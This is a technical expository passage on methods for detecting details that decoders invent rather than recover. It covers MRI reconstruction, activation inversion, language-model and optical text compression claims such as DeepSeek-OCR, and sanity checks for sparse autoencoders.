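Bhadra and colleagues simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual measurements and compared three reconstruction methods. They trained one, a U-Net, on 2,500 images of adult brains. The other two use no training images. PLS-TV favours smooth pictures, and deep image prior (DIP) fits an untrained network to the measurements. The table gives the median structural similarity inside the regions that the null-space map marked as hallucinated.

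| Test images | U-Net | PLS-TV | DIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult brains, as in training | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children's brains, from an epilepsy surgery dataset | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The trained prior had a clear advantage on familiar images but almost none on unfamiliar ones, where the U-Net also added false structures that the other methods did not. The children's images also came from different scanners, so anatomy may not explain the whole drop. In one adult image, all three methods produced the same false structure. It appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, because it came from an error in the simulated measurements rather than from a prior.

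The split applies only to linear encoders, and it can take a lot of computation for large images. For other encoders, an experimenter has to search for members of the feasible set by trial and error.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one detail. The experimenter encodes and decodes both with the same random seeds, then compares the codes and the outputs. Suppose a letter opens with "Dear Sir or Madam" and its code is "complaint to bank". The experimenter changes the greeting to "Hello Maria" and encodes the letter again. If the code stays the same, the decoder will write "Dear Sir or Madam" for both letters, so the greeting is a guess even for the first letter, where it is correct.

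| Code | Output | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The decoder guessed the detail |
| Different | Same | The code responds to the detail, but the decoder does not use it |
| Different | Changes to match | The decoder used information about the detail from the code |

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, ran such tests on image networks trained without labels. Such training rewards a network for giving similar codes to altered versions of the same picture, so many researchers believed that the codes do not record the alterations. Bordes and colleagues altered a test picture, encoded each version as 2,048 numbers, and generated three images from each code. The images showed changes in the object's size, changes in the background colour, and the change from colour to grey, so the code had kept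 all of these. They did not show a vertical shift. A smaller code from a later stage of the same networks kept the size but seemed to have lost the background colour and the change to grey. The researchers judged these results by eye.

If changing a detail changes the code, then the code depends on that detail but doesn't necessarily determine it. In the three-pixel example, raising the first pixel from 8 to 9 raises the stored average from 5 to 5.5, and a decoder's output may well become brighter there. But many other pairs of pixels also average 5.5, so the code doesn't determine the first pixel's value.

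#### How different is different?

Comparing codes requires a tolerance, because an exact comparison can make every detail look captured. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, 2025) proved that in standard language models, two different texts almost surely produce different activations at their last token. An exact comparison would therefore count even a comma as a detail that the activation captures. The researchers also compared the activations of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found no two that matched. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

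If the code is noisy, the noise sets the tolerance. When noise can move a code by up to ε, two originals whose noise-free codes are more than 2ε apart can never produce the same code. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a decoder whose outputs always fit the code can therefore invent only details that change the noise-free code by at most 2ε, even if the encoder is not linear. An activation has no such noise, so the experimenter must choose a tolerance. One option is to compare the change a detail makes in the activation with the change made by an edit that should not matter, such as a different spelling of the same word.

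Edits can also create inputs unlike those the encoder was trained on. A lesion pasted into a scan may have an unnaturally sharp edge, and the code may change because of the edge rather than the lesion. And a minimal pair tests only one alternative. A code that records only whether a disputed payment exceeded £100 will not change when £40 becomes £45, but it will when £40 becomes £4,000.

### Repeated decoding

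In repeated decoding, the experimenter draws many outputs from one code and compares them. This needs no edited inputs. If a detail varies between outputs, the code does not determine it and the decoder is filling it in. If a detail stays the same, the code may determine it, or the decoder's prior may make it nearly certain.

In the hypothetical brain scans, a decoder that samples at the true frequencies will fill the spot that the code omits with healthy tissue 95% of the time. The chance that 20 samples all show healthy tissue is therefore 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lesion. A decoder that always returns its most likely output will never produce a lesion.

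Comparing the outputs with those from null codes helps to show whether a stable detail comes from the code or from the decoder's prior. Suppose the original is a letter of complaint to a bank, and the null codes come from other such letters. If 99% of the outputs from the letter's own code begin with "Dear Sir or Madam", and so do 98% of those from the null codes, the greeting's stability comes from the prior. If 99% mention a payment of £40, against 1% with the null codes, the code supplied about log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits, of information about the amount. Another option is to give the original an unlikely value for the detail. Tests of compression use the extreme case, random text, which can't be predicted from any prior.

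Bordes and colleagues compared codes by decoding each one repeatedly. In images generated from the 2,048-number code, the animals kept the pose and size of the original, while pose and size varied much more with the smaller code. The researchers treated whatever the images shared as encoded, but that rule would also count features that nearly all pictures of the animal have.

They also checked whether the generated images fit the code. They encoded each generated image and ranked 50,000 real photographs by how close their codes were to that image's code. For Dino, a network trained without labels, the photograph that the original code came from had an average rank of 1.00, so it was almost always the closest. For a network trained with labels, the average rank was 5.65.

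Low variation among a decoder's outputs can even be a sign that it adds false details. Iagaru and colleagues measure the size of a feasible set by its diameter, the largest distance between any two of its members. They prove that if a decoder's outputs are realistic and fit the code, but all lie within a region less than half as wide as the feasible set, the decoder will add a false detail for at least one realistic original with that code. The same is true if the output hardly changes when noise shifts the code, so stable output is not evidence that the details are real.

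### Finding inputs that share an activation

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, combine repeated decoding with a check on every sample. Their aim is to find out what an activation inside a language model encodes. For an activation z, they define the ε-preimage as the set of all inputs x that produce nearly the same activation:

D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

Here f is the part of the model that computes the activation, D is a distance measure, and ε is a threshold. At that threshold, the activation encodes whatever all members of the set have in common.

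The set is far too large to list, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to generate inputs that could have produced a given activation. Ordinary sampling tends to stay too close to the original input, so they make the sampling more random and add noise to the activation. They then run each sampled input through the original model, measure how far the resulting activation is from z, and sort the samples by whether that distance is within the threshold. This check prevents the decoder's prior from adding false members to the set, though the prior can still cause the sampling to miss real ones.

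One test used a small model that counts how often a letter occurs in a string. At the letter's position, the letter was "g" and occurred three times in every input within the threshold. At a later position and layer, the inputs within the threshold still had a count of three but the letter varied, which shows that the model had passed on the count but little information about the letter.

Another model added three-digit numbers. For one activation, the inputs within the threshold had tens digits of 7 and 2, 6 and 3, or 1 and 8, so the activation encoded only that these digits sum to 9. Minimal pairs could easily have missed this. Changing 7 + 2 to 8 + 2 also changes the sum, so the resulting change in the activation would suggest that it encodes each digit. Only changing both digits while keeping their sum shows that the activation doesn't determine the individual digits, and few experimenters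 would think to try this.

#### What the threshold changes

The conclusion depends on the threshold ε. For one activation in the addition model, a very small ε led to the interpretation that the first number starts with 5 and the second with 7. A larger ε indicated only that the two numbers start with 5 and 7 in either order, and a still larger one only that one of them starts with 5. Huang and colleagues regard these as finer and coarser descriptions of the same activation. They advise basing ε on the size of difference that the rest of the model can probably detect.

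A threshold that is too small can make an activation appear to have content when it has none. At the plus sign, the samples closest to one activation all began with 98, as the original did, so the activation seemed to encode those digits. But the activations there were at most 0.0184 apart for any two inputs, well within the usual threshold of 0.1. Replacing the activation with its average had almost no effect on the model's answers, which confirmed the model did not use it.

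#### Missing members and misplaced credit

If the decoder systematically omits some kinds of input, the inputs it does produce will have too much in common, and the activation will seem to hold more information than it does. The addition task has only 810,000 possible inputs, so Huang and colleagues could compute how likely the decoder was to produce each one. For the activations they examined, it gave a reasonable probability to every input within the threshold. This check is impossible for ordinary text, so they suggest writing counterexamples to a proposed reading by hand and checking that these fall outside the threshold. The largest model they studied, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

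They also compared the probability the decoder gave each token when it had the real activation with the probability when it had a blank one containing no information about the sum. This applies the null-code comparison token by token, and it can credit the wrong token. Suppose an activation records only that an answer starts with 6, and the decoder writes "196 + 434 = 630". Once it has written 196, knowing the first digit of the answer makes a 4 more likely at the start of the second number, so the comparison credits the 4. When the decoder reaches the 6, the two numbers already imply it, so the activation adds almost nothing to its probability.

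### Editing the output and encoding it again

Re-encoding starts from the reconstruction, so it works even when the original is unavailable. The experimenter changes one detail of the reconstruction, encodes the edited version, and compares the codes from before and after the edit. If the codes match and both versions are realistic, the code does not determine that detail. For example, suppose a decoder has reconstructed a car's number plate from a blurred photograph. One could change a digit on the plate and blur the picture again. If the blurred picture is the same as before, the photograph does not show which digit is right.

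A changed code proves less than an unchanged one, because the code may still not determine the detail that was altered. In the three-pixel example, changing the output from (4, 6, 6) to (7, 6, 6) changes the code from (5, 6) to (6.5, 6), but changing it to (7, 3, 6) leaves the code at (5, 6), so the code does not determine the first pixel. Failing to find an altered output with the same code may therefore mean only that the search was poor.

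Iagaru and colleagues search a collection of real examples instead of making edits. For each code, their algorithm finds the largest distance between any two examples that fit the code to within the noise. This distance estimates the diameter of the feasible set, and a decoder whose outputs are realistic and fit the code can't introduce a false detail larger than the true diameter. Measuring distance only within a chosen region of the image tests a single detail. A limited collection gives an estimate that is too low, so a small estimate doesn't guarantee that the code determines the detail. Under suitable sampling conditions, the estimate approaches the true diameter as the collection grows.

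Sometimes a search can be complete. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a text from its activations in one layer, working from left to right. At each position, their algorithm runs the model on candidate tokens until it finds the one whose activation matches. It recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in about 28 seconds each on average. A tenth of the texts were random tokens, which no prior could have predicted. The algorithm still works if the error in the activations is less than half the distance between the closest candidates. But it needs the activations at every position, and a test usually concerns the activation at only one.

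The result of re-encoding also depends on how the encoder handles edited outputs. An encoder trained on real photographs may react to traces of the editing, or may give two unfamiliar pictures the same code when it would have given similarly different photographs separate codes. If the encoder is random, as when a language model writes the code, the same output can get a different code each time. The experimenter then has to encode each version several times and check whether the edit changes the code more than chance does.

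### Changing the code and encoding the result

An experimenter can also edit the code and follow the change through the output. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, decode a code z and encode the result again. With g for the decoder and f for the encoder, they call this the latent response function:

h(z) = f(g(z))

They replace one number in the code, z_j, with a fresh random value and measure how much each number k changes after the round trip:

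M_jk² = ½ E[(h_k(changed z) − h_k(z))²]

If M_jj is near 0, the encoder can't detect a change to number j from the output, often because of posterior collapse. If it is near 1, the encoder recovers the new value. The factor ½ is needed because the squared difference between two independent draws from a standard Gaussian averages 2. When j and k are different, M_jk measures how much changing one number also changes the other.

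Leeb and colleagues applied this test to an autoencoder with a 24-number code, trained on artificial images of coloured shapes. When they limited the replacements to values that should alter only the floor's colour, just two of the 24 numbers responded. The test also showed that number 4's correlation with the object's size was misleading. Changing number 20 affected number 4 but not vice versa, so number 20 mainly controlled the size.

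The response function shows which parts of a code affect the output, but not whether a particular detail of the output is a guess. For example, a decoder that opens every letter with "Dear Sir or Madam" can still return every number in the code intact. Later tests of written explanations similarly edit the code by deleting single claims.

The round trip has two sources of error. The encoder may not correctly encode images that only a decoder would produce, and the decoder may let irrelevant noise in the code affect its output. If h(z) is far from z, the encoder and decoder are inconsistent for that code. Changing one number at a time can also miss information that is spread over several numbers. Leeb and colleagues tested only simple datasets.

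Random replacement values can also create codes that no real input would produce. Hayashi measured how often encoder-based and decoder-based labels agree in a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST. They agreed for 77.0% of the codes sampled for real digits, but for only 52.5% of codes drawn at random from the distribution used to generate new images. A response measured on random codes may therefore not hold for the codes under test, so taking both the starting code and the replacement values from real inputs is safer.

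## Testing claims about compression

A strong decoder can be a legitimate part of a compression method. The aim is to store or send an original in few bits, and the code can leave out whatever the decoder can predict. The decoder's prior can still mislead, depending on whether the output must be exact and whether the claimed compression ratio accounts for the decoder.

### Exact and inexact reconstruction

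Lossless compression returns the original exactly. A language model can do this by arithmetic coding, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains step by step. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities under the model. The sender keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, divides that part among the symbols that could follow, and continues to the end of the text. If the model gives the first symbol a probability of 0.45 and the second 0.6, the interval shrinks to a width of 0.27. The message is a binary number that identifies the final interval. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the symbols.

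The length of the message is within two bits of

−Σ log₂ p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

which is the model's total loss on the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that compression therefore depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts.

A bad prediction makes the message longer but not wrong. Suppose a recipe mentions a white strawberry, and at that point the model gives "red" a probability of 90% and "white" 1%. Encoding "white" then takes 6.6 bits instead of the 0.15 that "red" would have taken, but the receiver still gets "white".

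Lossy compression allows the output to differ from the original, so a code can save those 6.6 bits by leaving out the colour. The decoder then writes "red". The resulting sentence reads well and has nearly all the same words, but it loses the original's one surprising fact.

Some lossy methods rely on such guesses by design. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) replaces a text with a shorter sequence of learned symbols whose meaning varies with context. The decoder infers each symbol's meaning from the neighbouring symbols and the text it has written so far. This works when the context determines the meaning, but the decoder will still write something plausible when it doesn't.

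### How the test text sets the ratio

In a hypothetical example, a code has 100 bits, and the sender and receiver share a language model that needs 1 bit per letter of English. The model can't predict random letters, so each one takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

| Test text | Bits per letter | Letters in 100 bits | Ratio to plain storage at 8 bits per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 100 | 8 |
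| Random letters | 4.7 | 21 | 1.7 |

The code holds 100 bits in both cases, so the ratio rises from 1.7 to 8 only because the test text changes. Claiming a ratio of 8 is fair for English prose but would mislead someone who wanted to store part numbers.

If the method is lossy, the limit leads to errors instead of longer codes. Someone fitting 100 random letters into 100 bits could store 21 of them and guess the other 79, getting about 24 of the 100 right. According to rate-distortion theory, the best possible accuracy for long random strings at one bit per letter is about 41%. Even the best possible code must lose accuracy on random text, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much of the English output was guesswork.

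Real compressors behave the same way. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) combined arithmetic coding with Pythia-160M, a small language model. The combination shrank books by a factor of 6.8 but random sequences of words by only 2.8. For zlib, a conventional compressor with no model of English, the factors were 2.3 and 1.8.

### Counting the decoder

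A compression ratio that ignores the decoder's size has no upper limit. A decoder that already contains the test text can return it from a single bit, much like the imaginary autoencoder that memorised every training digit. Adding the decoder's size to the message's size fixes this, because any text stored in the decoder then counts toward the total.

Delétang and colleagues reported compression rates for several language models, with and without counting the model's size at two bytes per parameter. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size for a gigabyte of English Wikipedia and a gigabyte of random data.

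| Compressor | Wikipedia, message only | Wikipedia, message and model | Random data, message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% | 100.0% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% | 100.0% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% | 224.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9% | 1,408.9% | 103.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3% | 14,008.3% | 100.8% |

These models are long out of date, but the accounting still applies. Chinchilla compressed the text to 8.3% of its original size, or about 0.66 bits per character, so the assumption of 1 bit per letter is the right order of magnitude. With the model included, the total was 140 times the size of the text. Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points more than LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text before the extra savings offset its 140 gigabytes of parameters.

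The small transformer compressed the Wikipedia file best when model size was counted, but it had been trained on the first tenth of that file, and using it to compress random data more than doubled the data's size. Chinchilla's prior was much broader. Although trained mostly on text, it compressed image patches and recorded speech better than PNG and FLAC, the standard lossless formats for images and sound.

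The appropriate rate depends on the use. An archive for readers who may not have the model has to include it. If two machines already run the same model for other purposes, the rate need only include the messages. In that case, the claim should name the exact model, because arithmetic decoding fails if the two sides compute different probabilities. The model should also predate the test text, since it may otherwise have memorised some of the text.

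Delétang and colleagues also mention counting the training program instead of the trained parameters. The receiver then trains the model while decoding. This gives large models a better compression rate, but both the sender and the receiver have to run the training.

### Long texts in a single vector

The main experiment by Kuratov and colleagues tests how much text a language model can recover from one input vector. They froze the model, placed a single adjustable vector in front of a text, and updated the vector for up to 5,000 steps until the model predicted the text from it. They searched for a separate vector for each text, without using an encoder. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose input vectors have 4,096 numbers, one vector was enough to recover 1,568 tokens from a book with at least 99% accuracy.

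They measured accuracy with teacher forcing, so the decoder could have predicted many of the tokens without the vector. To correct for this, they ran the same frozen model on the same text without the vector and compared the losses. The difference is the gain over prior, with a baseline that matches the decoder exactly.

They also varied the text, using books from a public collection, which the model had probably seen in training, and fan fiction published after October 2024, which was too recent for it to have seen. A third set consisted of random sequences of dictionary words, where most of the model's knowledge of language doesn't help. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

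| Text | Longest text recovered, in tokens | Extra tokens predicted because of the vector | Reduction in loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

Memorised books can't explain the result, because the fan fiction did about as well. On random words the longest text was only half as long, but the reduction in loss fell by just 7%. The vector's capacity is therefore roughly constant in bits, and the number of tokens it can hold depends on how predictable they are. (Some of the gain on random words may come from the vector indicating what kind of text to expect, which the baseline has to find out as it goes along.)

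Compressing 1,568 tokens into one vector reduces the number of positions a transformer has to process, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of that number. But the vector takes up more storage than the original text. At 16 bits per number, it occupies 65,536 bits, and Kuratov and colleagues put the true compression factor at about 0.8.

The search also took 10 to 20 minutes per text on a data-centre GPU for the larger models and longer texts. It proves that such vectors exist, but not that an encoder could produce them quickly. Kuratov and colleagues put the limit for lossless compression with existing encoders at about ten tokens per vector.

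### Text stored as images

Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, proposed a practical encoder that turns an image of a page into a small number of vectors, called vision tokens. A language model with 3 billion parameters then writes out the text from these tokens. *DeepSeek-OCR* also suggested that a chatbot could store the older parts of a conversation as vision tokens, lowering the resolution as they age.

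"DeepSeek-OCR: Contexts Optical Compression" tested its system on 100 English pages of 600 to 1,300 text tokens, using 64 vision tokens per page. Precision was 96.5% on pages of 600 to 700 text tokens, a compression ratio of 10.5, and 59.1% on pages of 1,200 to 1,300, a ratio of 19.7. The paper summarises this as 97% precision at ratios below 10 and about 60% at 20. The 60% figure is based on only four pages.

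The ratio again compares token counts. Each vision token is a vector of 1,280 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, 64 of them take up 1.3 million bits. A text token from a vocabulary of 129,000 needs at most 17 bits, so 1,000 of them take up 17,000 bits. The compressed page is about 77 times as large as the plain text. As with the single vectors, the possible benefit is less computation, but that saving must be weighed against the computation needed to generate the model's output, which *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) analyses for models that reason before they answer.

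#### Scrambled pages

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, asked how much of the precision came from the decoder's knowledge of language. They typeset the text of 112 English pages as images, altered it in several ways, and ran the released model on each version. One alteration replaced key words with absurd ones of similar appearance, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". Another shuffled the letters within 10% of the words. The last replaced the whole text with strings of 2 to 10 random mixed-case letters.

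| Text on the page | 64 vision tokens | 100 vision tokens | 256 vision tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The errors look like guesses from a prior. In a related test that swapped two letters in a word, the model turned "ayreadl" into "already". It also read "eepetadr", a shuffled "repeated", as "expected". If precision counts whole words, the loss of 11.3 points in the third row means that the model got hardly any of the shuffled words right with 64 vision tokens, and the loss of only 3.9 points with 256 means that it read more than half of them correctly. The decoder relies more on its prior when the code contains less information.

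Liang and colleagues go further and attribute most of the accuracy in the compressed modes to "linguistic hallucination", citing the fall from about 90% to 20%, but the fall doesn't establish that. A random letter in mixed case carries log₂ 52, or 5.7 bits, nearly six times the assumed one bit per letter of English, so any code of limited capacity would lose accuracy. They also didn't retrain the model on random text before testing it, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input, as in a swap with null codes. The milder alterations are better evidence because they leave most of the page unchanged.

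Eleven other systems read the same pages. PaddleOCR-v5 was the best of those with the older design, which separates character recognition from language modelling. Its precision fell only from 94.4% to 89.5% on random letters, so the pages were legible. The precision of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, fell from 98.7% to 56.8%. Reliance on the prior is therefore common among systems that go straight from image to text, but it varies a lot, and the larger version of MonkeyOCR still reached 80.0% on random letters.

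Two further tests are less informative than they seem. Liang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-OCR answered only about 20% of four-option questions about the pages correctly, which they took as a sign that compression destroys meaning. But its decoder got only 27.7% when given the plain text, so it could hardly answer such questions even without compression. They also found that precision fell to zero for texts of 8,500 to 10,500 tokens. Wei, Sun and Li trained the system on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, which may explain part of the collapse.

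#### Replies and a comparison of encoders

Wei, Sun and Li had themselves written that reading text back is not enough to validate this kind of compression, and they announced tests of whether a model can find single facts in long compressed texts. According to *RAGOCR* (2026), their next version, DeepSeek-OCR 2, instead improves the reading order on pages with complex layouts.

Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, removed the decoder's prior from the comparison by using DeepSeek-OCR's decoder for every code. They compared the 400-million-parameter vision encoder with two encoders that work directly on the text's token vectors. One averages neighbouring vectors and has almost no trainable parameters, and the other is a small trained network. All three encoders produced vectors of the same size. They trained each encoder together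 with its own copy of the decoder on 500,000 Wikipedia passages.

The small network reconstructed 1,000-token passages better than the vision encoder at every compression ratio, and averaging did about as well as the vision encoder at moderate ratios. All three methods used the same passages, so the gap reflects only the codes and how well each decoder learned to decode them. Good reconstruction from images therefore isn't evidence that images are a particularly good way to store text.

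Lee and colleagues also asked about names, dates and numbers that a reader could not guess without the passage. They measured the log probability of the correct answer, which was −1.07 with the full text. The alternative to compression was truncation, which keeps only the most recent tokens.

| Method | Log probability at a ratio of about 4 | At a ratio of about 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | −2.60 | −2.95 |
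| Vision encoder | −1.75 | −2.23 |
| Small trained network | −1.66 | −2.08 |

The vision codes contain some facts that the decoder could not have guessed, though a score of 20% on random letters might suggest otherwise, but they also lose many facts. At a compression ratio of about 9, the vision encoder closed 38% of the gap between truncation and the full text. Lee and colleagues ran each configuration once, only on Wikipedia, with questions written by a language model.

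### Good overlap scores with wrong facts

*When Less is More* (2026) tests for the error in its strawberry example. Its 27 compressors, which have 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, are trained to turn a text into a few vectors for a fixed decoder with 8 billion parameters. The test passages contradict common knowledge, for instance by stating that Einstein was born in France. The answer to a question then shows whether the reconstruction kept the altered fact or replaced it with the usual one.

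At a compression ratio of 16, the LLaMA compressor with 3 billion parameters scored 0.81 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and kept the altered fact in 82% of cases. The one with 90 billion scored 0.86 but kept the fact in only 65%. Scores on questions about who did what to whom also fell, from 83% to 60%, so choosing between these compressors by BLEU would have meant picking the less faithful one.

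The decoder was the same in both cases, so making it weaker would not necessarily solve the problem. The encoder also has a prior, and if it represents the white strawberry as a red one, even a decoder that reads the code perfectly will reconstruct a red strawberry. Only a comparison with the source will reveal the error.

In one of the paper's practical tests, a model answers questions that require several facts from a text. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 9.1 in a baseline without the text and 33.3 with the full text. With texts reconstructed from the smallest Qwen3 compressor's output, the score was 24.1, or 62% of the improvement the full text gave. With the largest compressor, it was 14.6, or 23%.

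Other methods also have trouble with surprising content. In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues studied models that condense long inputs into special "gist" tokens. The models did only slightly worse on questions about long documents, but they had difficulty recalling artificial test strings. The failure patterns the paper identifies include "lost if surprise".

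Researchers can also limit the decoder's prior directly. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) freezes each trained compressor and trains a new, randomly initialized 158-million-parameter decoder to reconstruct the text. Because this decoder has no pretraining, it allows a fairer comparison between compressors. However, the score is the reduction in loss relative to a uniform guess among 128,256 tokens, which has a loss of about 17 bits per token. The score can rank codes, but it overstates how much information they contain because this baseline is so weak.

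### What a compression claim should state

A reader can judge a compression claim if it includes the size of the code in bits, the decoder that both sides share, the type of text, and the error rate on strings that nobody could guess. The table lists these for DeepSeek-OCR with 64 vision tokens, using the results above.

| Item | DeepSeek-OCR with 64 vision tokens |
|---|---|
| Size of the code | 1.3 million bits at 16 bits per number, against about 17,000 for 1,000 plain text tokens |
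| Shared decoder | A language model with 3 billion parameters, about 6 gigabytes at two bytes each |
| Type of text | English pages of 600 to 1,300 tokens, with a precision of 59% to 97% depending on length |
| Unguessable strings | 20% precision on pages of random letters, with no separate figure for names and numbers on ordinary pages |

If the claimed benefit is faster processing, the claim should include the number of tokens as well as the number of bits. The type of text matters for reasons besides predictability. One wrong symbol can break a program, and *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) found that storing code as images preserves the overall context but loses exact symbols as the characters get smaller.

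For the last item, whole pages of random letters are a harsh test because they overload the code and look unlike anything in training. In a gentler test, the experimenter inserts a few random strings into ordinary documents, such as an eight-digit reference number in a letter to a bank. Each number adds only 26.6 bits, and the chance of guessing it is one in 100 million. The experimenter counts how many numbers come back exactly right and scores the rest of the letter separately. If 300 independent numbers all come back exactly right, the true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Invented surnames and altered facts can test for more natural-looking errors, although a decoder is more likely to guess them.

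## Testing sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to produce a code that people can read, whereas a compression method only has to recover the original from a short code. Interpretability researchers want each part of the SAE's code to stand for one thing that a language model represents, such as French text or a mention of a bank. Nobody has a list of those things to check against, so researchers have often taken a good reconstruction as evidence that the SAE found the right parts.

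### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

SAEs rest on the hypothesis that a model can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. Each activation would then be a sum of a few directions out of many, and an SAE tries to recover those directions.

The original is an activation x, a list of n numbers from one layer of the model at one token. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function f that sets most of the results to zero:

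z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

The code z has many more entries than x, but only a few are active, meaning that they are not zero. Each entry is a latent. The decoder stores one direction d_j for each latent. It scales the directions of the active latents by their values and adds them up, along with a fixed bias:

x̂ = Σ_j z_j d_j + b_dec

Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents. Newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the k largest values for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself.

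Most of the SAEs tested in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reconstruct activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each activation has 2,304 numbers. These SAEs have 73,728 latents, about 160 of which are active at a time in the main comparison.

The decoder is linear, but its dictionary holds about 170 million learned numbers (73,728 × 2,304), which record what typical activations look like. For example, if most complaints to banks are formal, training may build some formality into the direction of a latent for such complaints. The decoder will then add that formality to its reconstructions of informal complaints too.

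### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

Researchers usually report two scores for how faithful an SAE is. One is FVE, which most of them call explained variance. The other, loss recovered, measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives the reconstruction. The experimenter runs the model on a text, replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, lets the later layers finish the computation, and records the loss on the next token. The score places this loss between two others:

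loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

L_intact is the loss of the untouched model, and L_ablated is its loss when something uninformative replaces the activations.

The two scores can disagree because the model doesn't use all directions equally. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where the direction with the most variance had almost no effect on the model's output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

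In the splicing test, the rest of the language model acts as a second decoder, much stronger than the SAE's own. Its weights encode a great deal about language, and it may also receive information that never passed through the code. If the SAE reconstructs the output of only one component of a layer, the rest of the activation bypasses the SAE. If the experimenter replaces the activation at a single token, later layers can still use the intact activations at other tokens. Replacing the full activation at every token prevents both, but later layers can still combine the codes of many tokens, so they may recover a topic missing from one code from the codes of neighbouring tokens.

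The choice of L_ablated also has a large effect. In an invented example, the intact model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token, and splicing in the SAE raises it to 3.4.

| What replaces the activations in the baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11 | 0.95 |
| The mean activation | 7 | 0.90 |
| A coarse code | 4 | 0.60 |

Like other empty codes, zeros are an unfamiliar input, so they may make the baseline loss too high. The mean activation is a fairer substitute, but it contains no information about the current token. The coarse code could be the average activation for the current token, which lets the model guess the next word roughly as a table of common word pairs would. Shi and colleagues note that the benchmark SAEBench uses zeros, while other researchers argue for the mean, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

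The SAE adds 0.4 nats to the loss in all three rows, so the model gives the correct next token about two thirds of its former probability, as a geometric average, which sounds much less reassuring than 0.95.

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) shuffled the code by moving the values of the active latents to other latents, using the same random reassignment throughout. This made the increase in loss substantially larger for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, so the decoder depends on which latents are active. The result is limited, because the same would be true of an SAE with random directions if its encoder had learned to use them.

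### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested whether good reconstruction implies correct features in artificial data, where the correct features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each sample by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with 20 active on average, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

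When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance or slightly more, but they recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found only 3. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents per sample, which leaves fewer ways to reconstruct the data with wrong directions.

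In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. FVE therefore could not distinguish the best design from the rest.

Part of the gap between 71% and 7–9% arises because the second figure counts features equally, whereas FVE weights them by how much variance they contribute. With the frequencies used in this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the variance. A feature that is active in one sample out of 100,000 contributes about 0.00005% of the variance, so an SAE can drop it with almost no loss of FVE. This matters to anyone using an SAE to search for rare behaviour. But differences in frequency can't explain the result of the first version of the test, where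 all features were equally common.

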